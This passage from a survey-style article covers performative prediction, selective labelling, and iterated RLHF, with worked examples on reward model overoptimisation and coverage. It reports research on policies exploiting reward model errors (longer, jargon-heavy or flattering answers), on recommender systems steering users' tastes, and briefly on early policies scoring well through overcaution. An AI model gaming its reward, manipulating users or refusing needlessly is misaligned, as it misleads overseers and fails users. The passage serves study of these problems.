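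Even so, a third of the patients miss a follow-up that would have halved their risk. Farina and Perdomo present their result as explaining why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. It does explain why the predictions stop swinging widely, but they acknowledge that a stable mixture can still have bad results.

They also cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that helps explain why mixtures are needed. When the data respond strongly to the model, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The theorem for mixtures extends to several learners that shape one another's data, as a policy and a reward model do in iterated RLHF.

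### Estimating how people respond

To find an optimal model, developers have to know how the data would change under models they haven't deployed. In the coin example, they could deploy θ = 0 and then θ = 0.2 and see heads rise from 70 to 74 per cent. Raising θ by 0.2 raises the probability of heads by 0.04, so ε = 0.2. The formula μ/(1 − 2ε) then gives the optimum, 0.333, without further experiments.

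ε is hard to measure precisely. To estimate it to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need about 15,500 coins for each model. A larger difference in θ between the models would produce a larger effect, which takes fewer cases to measure, but it would also expose people to worse predictions. For example, comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.5 would take only about 2,300 coins for each model, but the model with θ = 0.5 predicts that every type 1 coin will land heads, when only 80 per cent do.

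Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for models with many parameters. It assumes that each case equals a baseline plus an effect proportional to the model's parameters θ, so z = z₀ + Mθ. In the first stage, developers deploy randomly chosen models and use linear regression to estimate M, then deploy a model with θ = 0 to collect baseline cases. In the second stage, they use the estimate of M and the baseline cases to simulate the data for any other model, and search for the model with the lowest risk.

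A more general approach is to make small random changes to the deployed model and see whether its performative risk rises or falls. This requires fewer assumptions than the two-stage method but far more data. With d parameters and a target of coming within Δ of the lowest possible risk, the number of cases needed is proportional to d/Δ for the two-stage method and roughly to d²/Δ² for the general approach. For 100 parameters and a target of 0.01, d/Δ is 10,000 and d²/Δ² is 100 million, before multiplying by constants that differ between the methods.

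In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand cases, while the general approach had not fully converged after a million. Both found more accurate models than repeated retraining when applicants' responses were weak. The two-stage method had an advantage because the simulated applicants responded exactly as it assumes. With real applicants, collecting more data would not correct an error in the assumed form of the response.

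Other methods get more information from each deployment. After deploying a model, developers can use the resulting data to calculate how well any other model would have done on it. If they also know a limit on how much the data can shift for a given change in the model, they can rule out models that would do badly even in the most favourable case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses this to avoid deploying many bad models, but the number of rounds it needs still grows quickly with the number of parameters.

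Developers can sometimes use existing records to learn how people respond to predictions, by training a model to predict the outcome from both X and the past prediction. The records must include the predictions, and people with similar features must have received different ones, a condition similar to overlap. If the old model was a smooth function of X with no randomness, the effect of its predictions may be impossible to separate from that of X. Random variation in the predictions solves this problem, and a model that sorts people into a few risk categories can also help.

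### Evidence from hospitals and schools

Most experiments on performative prediction simulate people's responses, so they provide little evidence about how large the effects are in practice. There is some evidence from real decisions in medicine and education, but it is limited.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show mathematically that a model can harm patients and still appear to predict well. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 cancer patients with radiotherapy, of whom 100 had slow-growing tumours and 100 had fast-growing ones. After a year, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. Without radiotherapy, there would still be 60 survivors in the first group but only 20 in the second.

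A model trained on these records predicts a survival rate of 40 per cent for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 per cent for the others. If the hospital then reserves radiotherapy for patients with at least a 50 per cent predicted chance of survival, it stops giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20 more people in every 200 die. However, the model gets better at distinguishing survivors from patients who die, as its chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died rises from 0.60 to 0.71, counting ties as half.

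The hospital could detect the problem by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted rates with actual ones. The model predicted 40 per cent survival for the second group, but only 20 per cent survived. If the hospital responds only by retraining the model, the new model will predict 20 per cent. It will be stable and well calibrated, but the hospital will continue to withhold a treatment that works.

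Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed the outcomes. A useful model for hospital readmissions should therefore appear to overestimate risk once staff act on it. These results show that ordinary accuracy checks can mislead hospitals, but not how often real models have harmed patients in this way.

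The best evidence from education concerns a system that Wisconsin's education department used from 2012 to 2023 to predict which students would drop out. It used more than 40 features to score students in grades 6 to 9. A warning that works should make its own prediction wrong, because the school helps the student, who then graduates. However, Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did.

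*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of data on a system that accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no benefit. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump in graduation among students on the high-risk side of a cutoff, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

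If the effect was as small as these estimates suggest, the difference between a stable and an optimal model would hardly matter in Wisconsin. It matters more whether schools needed individual predictions at all. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools and districts could identify likely dropouts just as reliably, because the state is so segregated. According to the 2025 version of the study, individual predictions may add little where inequality largely determines the outcome, even if the predictions are accurate and schools have effective ways to help.

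### Accuracy gained by steering people

A developer who minimises performative risk has a reason to make people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make this explicit by splitting the risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model already in use:

The performative risk of a model θ, written PR(θ), is its risk on the data that results from deploying it. Given data that results from deploying another model φ, we can write PR(θ) = [risk of θ on data from φ] + [risk of θ on its own data − risk of θ on data from φ]. The second term is the change in θ's risk when the data comes from deploying θ instead of φ.

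They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second part "steering". In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the risk on existing data from 0.1875 to 0.194. Steering then lowers the risk by 0.011, to 0.183, so the whole improvement comes from changing the coins' behaviour.

In the cancer example, this would reward the hospital for letting patients die. After the hospital withdraws radiotherapy, the retrained model has an average squared error of 0.20. Any model that led doctors to treat everyone would have an error of at least 0.24, because survival in the second group would be closer to 50 per cent and so harder to predict. The harmful model is both stable and performatively optimal.

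Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, calculate how far an optimal model would distort its predictions. In one example, a drug company estimates how often its drug works, and optimistic estimates improve results through the placebo effect. Suppose the drug cures 60 per cent of patients and the response to the estimate has a strength of 0.3 in their model. Ordinary training would lead the company to announce 60 per cent, which would be correct. To minimise performative risk, it would have to announce 67.5 per cent, and about 62 per cent of patients would recover. If the response had a strength of 0.5 or more, the company would have to claim that the drug always works.

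Krueger, Maharaj and Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the incentive may also affect systems whose developers never meant to reward steering. A recommender system, for example, could improve its scores by making users' tastes easier to predict. In their experiments, an outer training process that favoured the most successful learners could bring out this behaviour. Moving learners between environments, so that they didn't benefit from their own influence, reduced it.

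Miller and colleagues respond that the loss should count a model's effects on people as well as its errors. In the cancer example, adding 1 to the loss for each death gives a total of 0.80 per patient when the hospital withholds radiotherapy and about 0.75 when it treats everyone, so the better policy has the lower loss. This approach works well when developers can measure the harm and agree on its weight, but it helps much less with a harm such as narrowing people's tastes, which is hard to measure or even define.

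Another reply is that ordinary retraining also steers people, though nobody plans it. Tsoy and colleagues find that when people respond against the prediction, retraining can change outcomes more than minimising performative risk does. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that road A will be less busy than road B, and drivers respond with a strength of −0.3. If the app announces 60 per cent, the chance falls to 54 per cent. If it uses the model with the lowest performative risk, it announces about 54 per cent and the true chance is about 56 per cent, which is closer to the original figure. This comparison assumes that drivers adapt before the app updates its forecast. When the app updates faster than drivers adapt and the response is strong, minimising performative risk can make traffic swing back and forth between the roads.

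Steering an outcome can also be the purpose of a prediction, as when a hospital predicts readmissions in order to prevent them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate over whether such effects are a possible benefit or something models should correct for. For a hospital, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Squared error doesn't measure direction, because a group in which everyone dies is as easy to predict as one in which everyone survives. The objection therefore applies most strongly to using accuracy as the only goal, and much less to estimating a model's effects in order to avoid harm.

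A company's power over people limits how much it can reduce its risk through steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define this performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies offering interchangeable services have none. Real services are rarely interchangeable, so competition would probably reduce steering without eliminating it.

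### When outcomes are also missing

The theory above assumes that developers see a representative sample of D(θ), the data that results from deploying a model. Selective labels violate this assumption because a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to, and retraining fits the model to that part of D(θ). A model can therefore appear stable only because the evidence against it is missing, as when the policing urn model sends every patrol to one district. Lending to everyone would supply the missing outcomes but would not remove performativity.

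The two problems occur together whenever a prediction affects both whether someone is accepted and on what terms. Suppose a bank normally lends to low-risk applicants at 5 per cent interest, and 10 per cent of them default. In a trial, it lends to a random sample of the people it would usually decline, but charges them 15 per cent because the model rates them as risky. If 30 per cent of this group default, declined applicants appear three times as risky as accepted ones.

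The random sample supplies the missing outcomes, but the bank still doesn't know how much of the difference the interest rate caused. To find out, it would also have to assign the rate at random. If 20 per cent of declined applicants default at 5 per cent interest, they are twice as risky as accepted applicants on the same terms, and the higher rate accounts for the other 10 percentage points.

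## Why preference data on a model's own outputs are selectively labelled

In RLHF, any prompt has far more possible responses than the model will ever produce, and nobody finds out how raters would have judged the rest.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe this selective labelling in terms of causal inference. They treat a prompt and two responses as a treatment that a rater receives with some probability, called the propensity. The rater has a potential preference for every possible pair, but the data record only the preference for the pair shown. Wei relates selective labels to contextual bandits, problems in which decision-makers see only the result of the action they chose. Much of the theory of RLHF also uses contextual bandits.

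| Lending | Preference data |
|---|---|
| An applicant with features X | A prompt x and a possible response a |
| The bank decides to lend | The policy samples the response and developers send it to a rater |
| Repayment or default | The rater's preference between that response and another |
| A refused applicant | A response that the policy never sampled |
| Propensity | The chance that the policy produces the response and a rater judges it |
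| Overlap | Coverage |
| Retraining on loans the last model approved | Iterated RLHF |

One row fits loosely, because a loan has an outcome of its own, whereas a preference belongs to a pair of responses.

### One rare response

Suppose the reference policy gives an unusual response to some prompt with a probability of 0.001. If developers sample 1,000 pairs of responses (2,000 in all), this one appears about twice on average, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it doesn't appear at all. Suppose also that raters would like it as much as the others, whose correct score is 0, and that the reward model scores those others correctly. If raters see the response twice, it has a one in four chance of winning both comparisons and the same chance of losing both, so the reward model could easily score it too high or too low.

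Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 0.001, the reward model overrates that response by 2, and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies the response's reference probability by exp(2/0.25), or about 2,981. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the policy gives this response about 75 per cent of the time. A test on fresh responses from the reference policy would hardly reveal the problem, because the error adds only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 to the average squared error of the scores. On the new policy's responses, the average squared error is about 3.

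If developers then collect 1,000 pairs from the new policy, about 376 of them will compare this response with a different one. The reward model predicts that this response will win 88 per cent of those comparisons, but it will win only about half. Retraining on these labels should lower the response's score to about 0 and return its probability to about 0.001.

If the reward model underrates the response by 2, the response's probability falls to about 0.001 × exp(−8), or 3 in 10 million. Another 1,000 pairs would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including it, and developers would need about 1.5 million pairs to expect to see it once. New on-policy labels therefore correct overestimates far more readily than underestimates. A bank has the same problem with applicants whose risk it overestimates.

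Little is lost here, since the other responses are just as good. The loss is much greater if raters would have preferred the rare response. If it deserved a score of 2, the best policy would give it 75 per cent of the time, but with a score of −2 it would still almost never appear. A milder underestimate is easier to correct. If the response deserved 2 and got 0, it would still appear about twice in every 1,000 pairs, and its score could gradually rise as those pairs were labelled.

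Recovery also depends on the reference policy. If developers keep the original reference, correcting the score restores the response's probability at the next round of training. If they replace the reference with the latest policy, even a correct score of 0 leaves its probability at 3 in 10 million.

The figure of 0.001 makes more sense for a kind of response, such as answers that open with a compliment, than for an exact wording. If a response has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. No data set could cover every exact wording, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that every combination of the features that matter to raters, such as topic and tone, has some chance of appearing.

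Under that condition, a reward model can learn about an unseen response from labels on similar ones, so developers can sometimes correct an underestimate without sampling the response. The condition fails if two features always occur together. For example, if a model answers every work-related question formally, nobody learns whether raters would prefer an informal answer.

### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

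There is good evidence that reward models become less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses in their training data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters, so they could check a smaller preference model's judgements throughout training. The smaller model grew less accurate as the policy trained against it drifted from the original data. The experiment measures disagreement between two models, so the size of the effect could differ with human raters.

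More data from the original policy may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if no version of the reward model can match human preferences on every response, training finds the version that best fits the responses the original policy tends to give. A different version would fit the new policy's responses better, and the two versions would still differ even with unlimited data from the original policy.

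Suppose that raters like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike them beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. If nearly all the training responses are 100 to 200 words long, the best line slopes upwards, and the policy will learn to write 600-word answers. Ackermann and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small simulation with a very simple reward model. The policy's true reward rose at first and then fell, as the reward model lost accuracy on the policy's new choices.

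*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests preference models, including reward models and general language models acting as judges, on responses that exaggerate a single feature. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or heavier on jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

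The errors had some basis in the training data. In a sample of the data behind the reward models, when only one of two responses contained a list or similar structure, raters chose that one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. This slight preference for jargon might do little harm on ordinary responses, but a policy that learns to add more and more jargon could exploit it. New labels would expose that error only if raters disliked the jargon-heavy responses. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so their labels would correct a reward model's bias toward flattery less reliably.

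A reward can also stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with scores from a judge model whose stated probabilities the researchers had calibrated. They checked all 25,600 responses in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. These were short runs on questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about long runs on questions of taste, where there are more ways to score well without being right.

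### How much coverage learning requires

Theorists measure coverage by dividing a response's probability under a new policy by its probability in the data. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient, and a high value means poor coverage. In the example of the rare response, the coefficient is about 749. The average squared error on the new policy's responses can be up to that many times the error on the original responses, and in the example it reaches that limit.

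*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. RLHF counts as online here because the policy produces new responses during training, though a fixed reward model scores them and raters supply no new labels. Basic DPO is offline because it uses only the responses in the original data.

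DPO needs global coverage, meaning the ratio must stay below some limit for every possible policy. To see why, suppose the reference gives two responses 50 per cent each and never gives a third. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each labelled pair, so a policy that gives the first two 50 per cent each has the same loss as one that gives them 5 per cent each and the third 90 per cent. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when the scores implied by its policy are almost correct for the responses in the data.

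RLHF needs only local coverage, a limit on the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. It computes the KL penalty on the policy's own new responses, so the penalty is infinite for any response the reference never gives. This keeps the policy close to the data as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. However, the guarantee weakens as the coverage coefficient rises, and with a coefficient of 749 it would be of little practical use. Local coverage prevents the worst failures but doesn't make a reward model accurate on rare responses.

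In one summarisation experiment, Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses. This raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate against the comparison summaries from 42 to 46 per cent, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced its KL divergence from the reference model from 45 to 27. Both versions used the same labels, which supports their explanation.

Coverage probably doesn't fully explain why online methods do better. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four tasks and found that the online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence. They then trained the offline method on a shuffled copy of all the labelled response pairs from online training. This gave it the same coverage, but its results improved little, except on one set of chatbot comparisons. Heavy shuffling made the results worse, but light shuffling did not. Results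 seem to depend on whether the data resemble what the policy produces at each point in training, as well as on whether they contain the right responses.

When raters or another labeller judge new responses in each round, coverage can improve. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple class of policies in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. The first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target, which is the best policy under the KL penalty. The policy's new responses then represent the target's better, so the next batch is more informative.

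If C is the coverage coefficient, ε the error that developers will accept and R a limit on how far the target can be from the starting policy, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as follows:

- offline: C/ε²
- on-policy: the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε²

With C = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 4, the first formula gives 100,000 and the second about 3,700, before multiplying by constants. The theorem assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels follow somebody else's preferences, the policy will converge to those instead.

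This improvement can start only if the first batch is large enough to contain some information about the good responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what happens otherwise. There are only two possible responses, and the reference rarely gives the better one. An online version of DPO that labels one new pair each round may remain well short of the best policy for as many as ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is only 6 rounds when the weight β is 0.05, but about 134,000 when it is 0.01. Kim and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the delay could be trivial or prohibitive within the normal range.

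*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related limit for a broad class of algorithms. To find one hidden high-reward response, such an algorithm must either sample about as many responses as the coverage coefficient or carry out a search that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These results support the claim that on-policy sampling alone gives developers no efficient way to find a good response that the model hardly ever produces.

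Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, they prove that developers can sample from the current best estimate of the optimal policy, with no special bonus for exploring. This works because, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't raise or lower any response's starting probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.25 that factor is about 55, so a response that starts with probability 0.001 never falls below about 2 in 100,000.

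The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues' bound on the total loss from learning includes the same factor, exp(1/β), which is about 485 million when β = 0.05. Their algorithm also draws one response in every pair from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces an underrated response with probability 0.001, that response would keep appearing in about one in 1,000 pairs, however rarely the new policy produced it.

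### What developers know that a bank does not

Developers can calculate exactly how likely a policy was to give a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, whereas a bank has to estimate how likely its loan officers were to approve each applicant. Ackermann and colleagues use these probabilities to reweight old comparisons for a new policy. They also point out that a language model normally gives every possible response a probability above zero, so overlap holds in theory. In practice, a response with a probability of 3 in 10 million will almost never be sampled for labelling.

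Unlike banks, developers can also obtain a missing label months afterwards. They can write an unsampled response themselves, or have another model produce it, and send it to a rater. A bad response wastes only the rater's time, so exploration is much easier to justify here than in lending or bail.

Human preference data still isn't cheap. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 and says the data might be delivered over six weeks. Developers must also decide which of the countless missing responses are worth labelling, and the reward model's scores are a poor guide for finding responses it underrates.

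The most important difference from lending is that nobody in a controlled pipeline selects using private information, as a loan officer can. The policy samples responses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the prompt. If developers also choose the prompts and assign raters at random, preferences are missing at random given the prompt and the responses. The main selection problem is then poor coverage rather than unobservables. Discarding some of the comparisons can reintroduce hidden selection, and Lambert expects teams to discard much of the data from early batches.

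### When users supply the labels

Many companies also collect feedback from their models' users. These users choose the model, write the prompt and decide whether to give feedback, and each choice can depend on things the company doesn't record.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely than other users to ask about obscure topics and to prefer highly technical answers. Suppose 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of other users prefer the technical answer to an obscure question. If experts ask 90 per cent of such questions, the data will show a 75 per cent preference for technical answers. If experts make up only 10 per cent of all users, the preference across all users would be 35 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is accurate for the people who now ask these questions, just as the strict loan officer's default rate was accurate for the people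 he approved, but the company would be wrong to use it to decide how to answer everyone else.

Users' choice of model could have a similar effect, though this is an argument by analogy. If people who dislike long answers move to a competitor, the ratings of those who stay will make long answers look more popular than they are.

Most users never give feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that users often give explicit feedback on less than a few per cent of interactions, and both it and *WildFeedback* (2024) report that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user, and 1 per cent of satisfied users and 3 per cent of dissatisfied users respond. The company receives 80 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, so satisfaction appears to be 57 per cent instead of 80. If these response rates were the same for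 every model, the company could still rank its models correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the rates vary, for instance because one model gets more questions on topics where people tend to complain.

Some companies treat actions such as copying an answer as a sign of approval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the recorded signal as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. This equation has the same form as the one for loans and the same ambiguity, because a zero can mean that the user disliked the answer or that they were not disposed to act on it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. A reward model that treats every zero as dislike would learn to favour factual answers merely because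 people copy them more often.

In these settings the company can still calculate the probability that its model gave a response, but not the probability that the user rated it. It can send logged conversations to paid raters to fill in labels that users never supplied. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery. Giving the two jobs to different people, with raters assigned at random, would also remove the confounding in the medical example. But the rater would then have to guess what the prompt's writer needed.

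## What repeated rounds of RLHF do to the reward model

Developers began repeating the RLHF cycle because their reward models were least reliable on the best responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant trained on the choices of crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked the better of two responses at each turn. The reward model predicted most choices well but was less accurate when both responses had high scores. Such pairs are harder to judge, and the training data contained few of them because the models that wrote the responses rarely produced very good ones.

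To see how far they could push training, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with both. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimisation. The test would miss any mistake that both reward models shared.

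Their remedy was to collect new comparisons on the best policy they had, add them to the old ones, and train a new reward model and policy. They did this roughly once a week for five weeks. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they compared two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the original model. The other drew equally on the original model, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and the policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence from human raters that the choice of responses to label matters, although only a third of the mixture came from repeated RLHF and the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project.

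The instructions to raters also left the data with few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. When crowdworkers tested the model for harmful behaviour, they chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. Some early policies scored well by being overly cautious about anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More rounds with the same instructions would probably not have filled this gap.

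Meta adopted a similar cycle for its chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that each round of training changed the model's responses, so the team collected new comparisons on the latest version before training it again. The formal description in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) adds each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives another reason to retrain, which is that a response's score depends on the responses it was compared with. Suppose raters choose A over B 90 per cent of the time but split evenly between A and C and between B and C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three pairs, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

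### Overoptimisation in a single round

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens without new data. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated rater and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, its score from the simulated rater rose and then fell.

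Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit these curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the simulated rater's score changes by

- d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning
- d(α − βd) when the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks the best.

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Under the second formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

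Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak of the simulated rater's score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect on the simulated rater's score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

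### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended this kind of experiment to repeated rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a simulated rater with 7 billion. Each round had five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
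2. The simulated rater picks the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers combine these comparisons with earlier ones and train a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint.
4. They decide whether to use this reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting policy and train it for 6,000 steps against the resulting reward, with a small KL penalty.

They ran each design for four rounds, using eight random seeds for all but one design, which used four. During training, they regularly compared the reward model's scores with the simulated rater's on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

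| Choice | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters; larger gains from combining scores with 160 million |
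| Starting policy | The base policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The base policy was the most robust |

In the first round, the simulated rater's score collapsed once the policy had moved far from the base policy, and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. When the researchers kept all the comparisons and restarted from the base policy, the gap between the reward model and the simulated rater narrowed with each round. Most designs gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

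Average scores did not reflect all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence, even in later rounds. Training favours the highest-scoring responses, so errors among those responses matter more than their share of the average suggests.

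Both the source and the number of comparisons seem to matter. In the design that kept only the latest comparisons and restarted from the base policy, the fourth reward model had no more data than the first, but it avoided the collapse at high KL divergence. The improvement must have come from labelling different responses. Training on all 4,000 comparisons from the four rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A fixed-size sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of that further gain probably came from having more comparisons.

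The experiment did not test one round of 4,000 comparisons from the base policy, so we cannot tell how much of the total improvement required repeated rounds. The first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found in their setting, so it may have been unusually easy to improve on.

### Why the gains become smaller

Later rounds would add less even if every comparison were equally useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

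√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They prove this for a simplified model in which policies choose among responses with normally distributed quality. The formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated rater with 70 billion parameters.

If K is large and every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the gain by 4.9 per cent. The next thousand raises it by 2.6 per cent and the thousand after that by 1.8 per cent, which resembles the flattening after three rounds. If K is smaller than log M, extra comparisons don't help until developers let the policy move further.

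The theorem assumes that nobody uses information about the responses' quality to choose which pairs to label. Repeated RLHF breaks this assumption on purpose, because each policy's responses reflect earlier labels. Well-chosen pairs might beat the limit, so the formula doesn't prove that a fourth or fifth round will be disappointing.

### Why overoptimised policies seldom recover

Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the latest policy worked worse than restarting from the base policy, even though restarting discards the previous round's training. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score from the simulated rater never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The reward models were training on new comparisons throughout, so better labels alone did not repair the policy.

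One cause is that a policy concentrates its probability on fewer responses as training continues. Suppose it has two possible responses to a prompt and gives each half the time. Of 1,000 sampled pairs, about 500 will contain both. If it gives one of them 99 per cent of the time, only about 20 pairs will contain both, and the other 980 will provide no evidence about which is better. The policy also rarely produces responses that the reward model underrates, so new labels seldom correct those errors. Bai and colleagues had noticed the loss of variety and responded by collecting data from several versions of their policy at once.

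Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, which sets the parameters of the next starting policy to

(1 − η) × the previous starting policy + η × the previous trained policy,

where η is between 0 and 1. On average, this blend improved from round to round, particularly with the larger reward model, but it didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. It might overtake restarting if the rounds continued, as Wolf and colleagues suggest, but four rounds were too few to find out.

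### The policy's effect on the next reward model

Each round of RLHF trains the policy as if the reward model were fixed, although the policy's responses will become training data for the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) calculate the policy's effect on the next reward model, which this omits. They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader, and the reward model is the follower, with parameters φ that adjust to fit labels on the policy's responses.

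Other papers reverse the order. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the designer of the reward model leads, and the policy responds by exploiting any mistakes in it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used both orders. Within a single round, the reward model comes first. Over several rounds, the policy's responses also determine the next reward model, the effect Gauthier and colleagues study.

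Let J(θ, φ) be the usual training objective, which is the average score minus the KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the responses of policy θ. If the leader takes retraining into account, its objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Changing θ affects F directly and also through the reward model. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary RLHF uses only the first term. To find the second, let L be the reward model's loss. Retraining stops where L can't be reduced any further, so its slope ∂L/∂φ is zero. When θ changes slightly, φ* has to move just enough to keep that slope at zero:

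(∂²L/∂φ²) × (dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0.

Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting gives the second term:

−(∂J/∂φ) × (∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × (∂²L/∂φ∂θ).

The first factor measures how the reward model's parameters affect the policy's score. The second is large when the data only loosely determine those parameters, and the third measures how a change in the policy's responses changes the data's effect on them. Gauthier and colleagues call the whole term the parameter-steering gradient. The derivation assumes that L is strongly convex, so that retraining always has a single best result.

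### A reward model that fits but misleads

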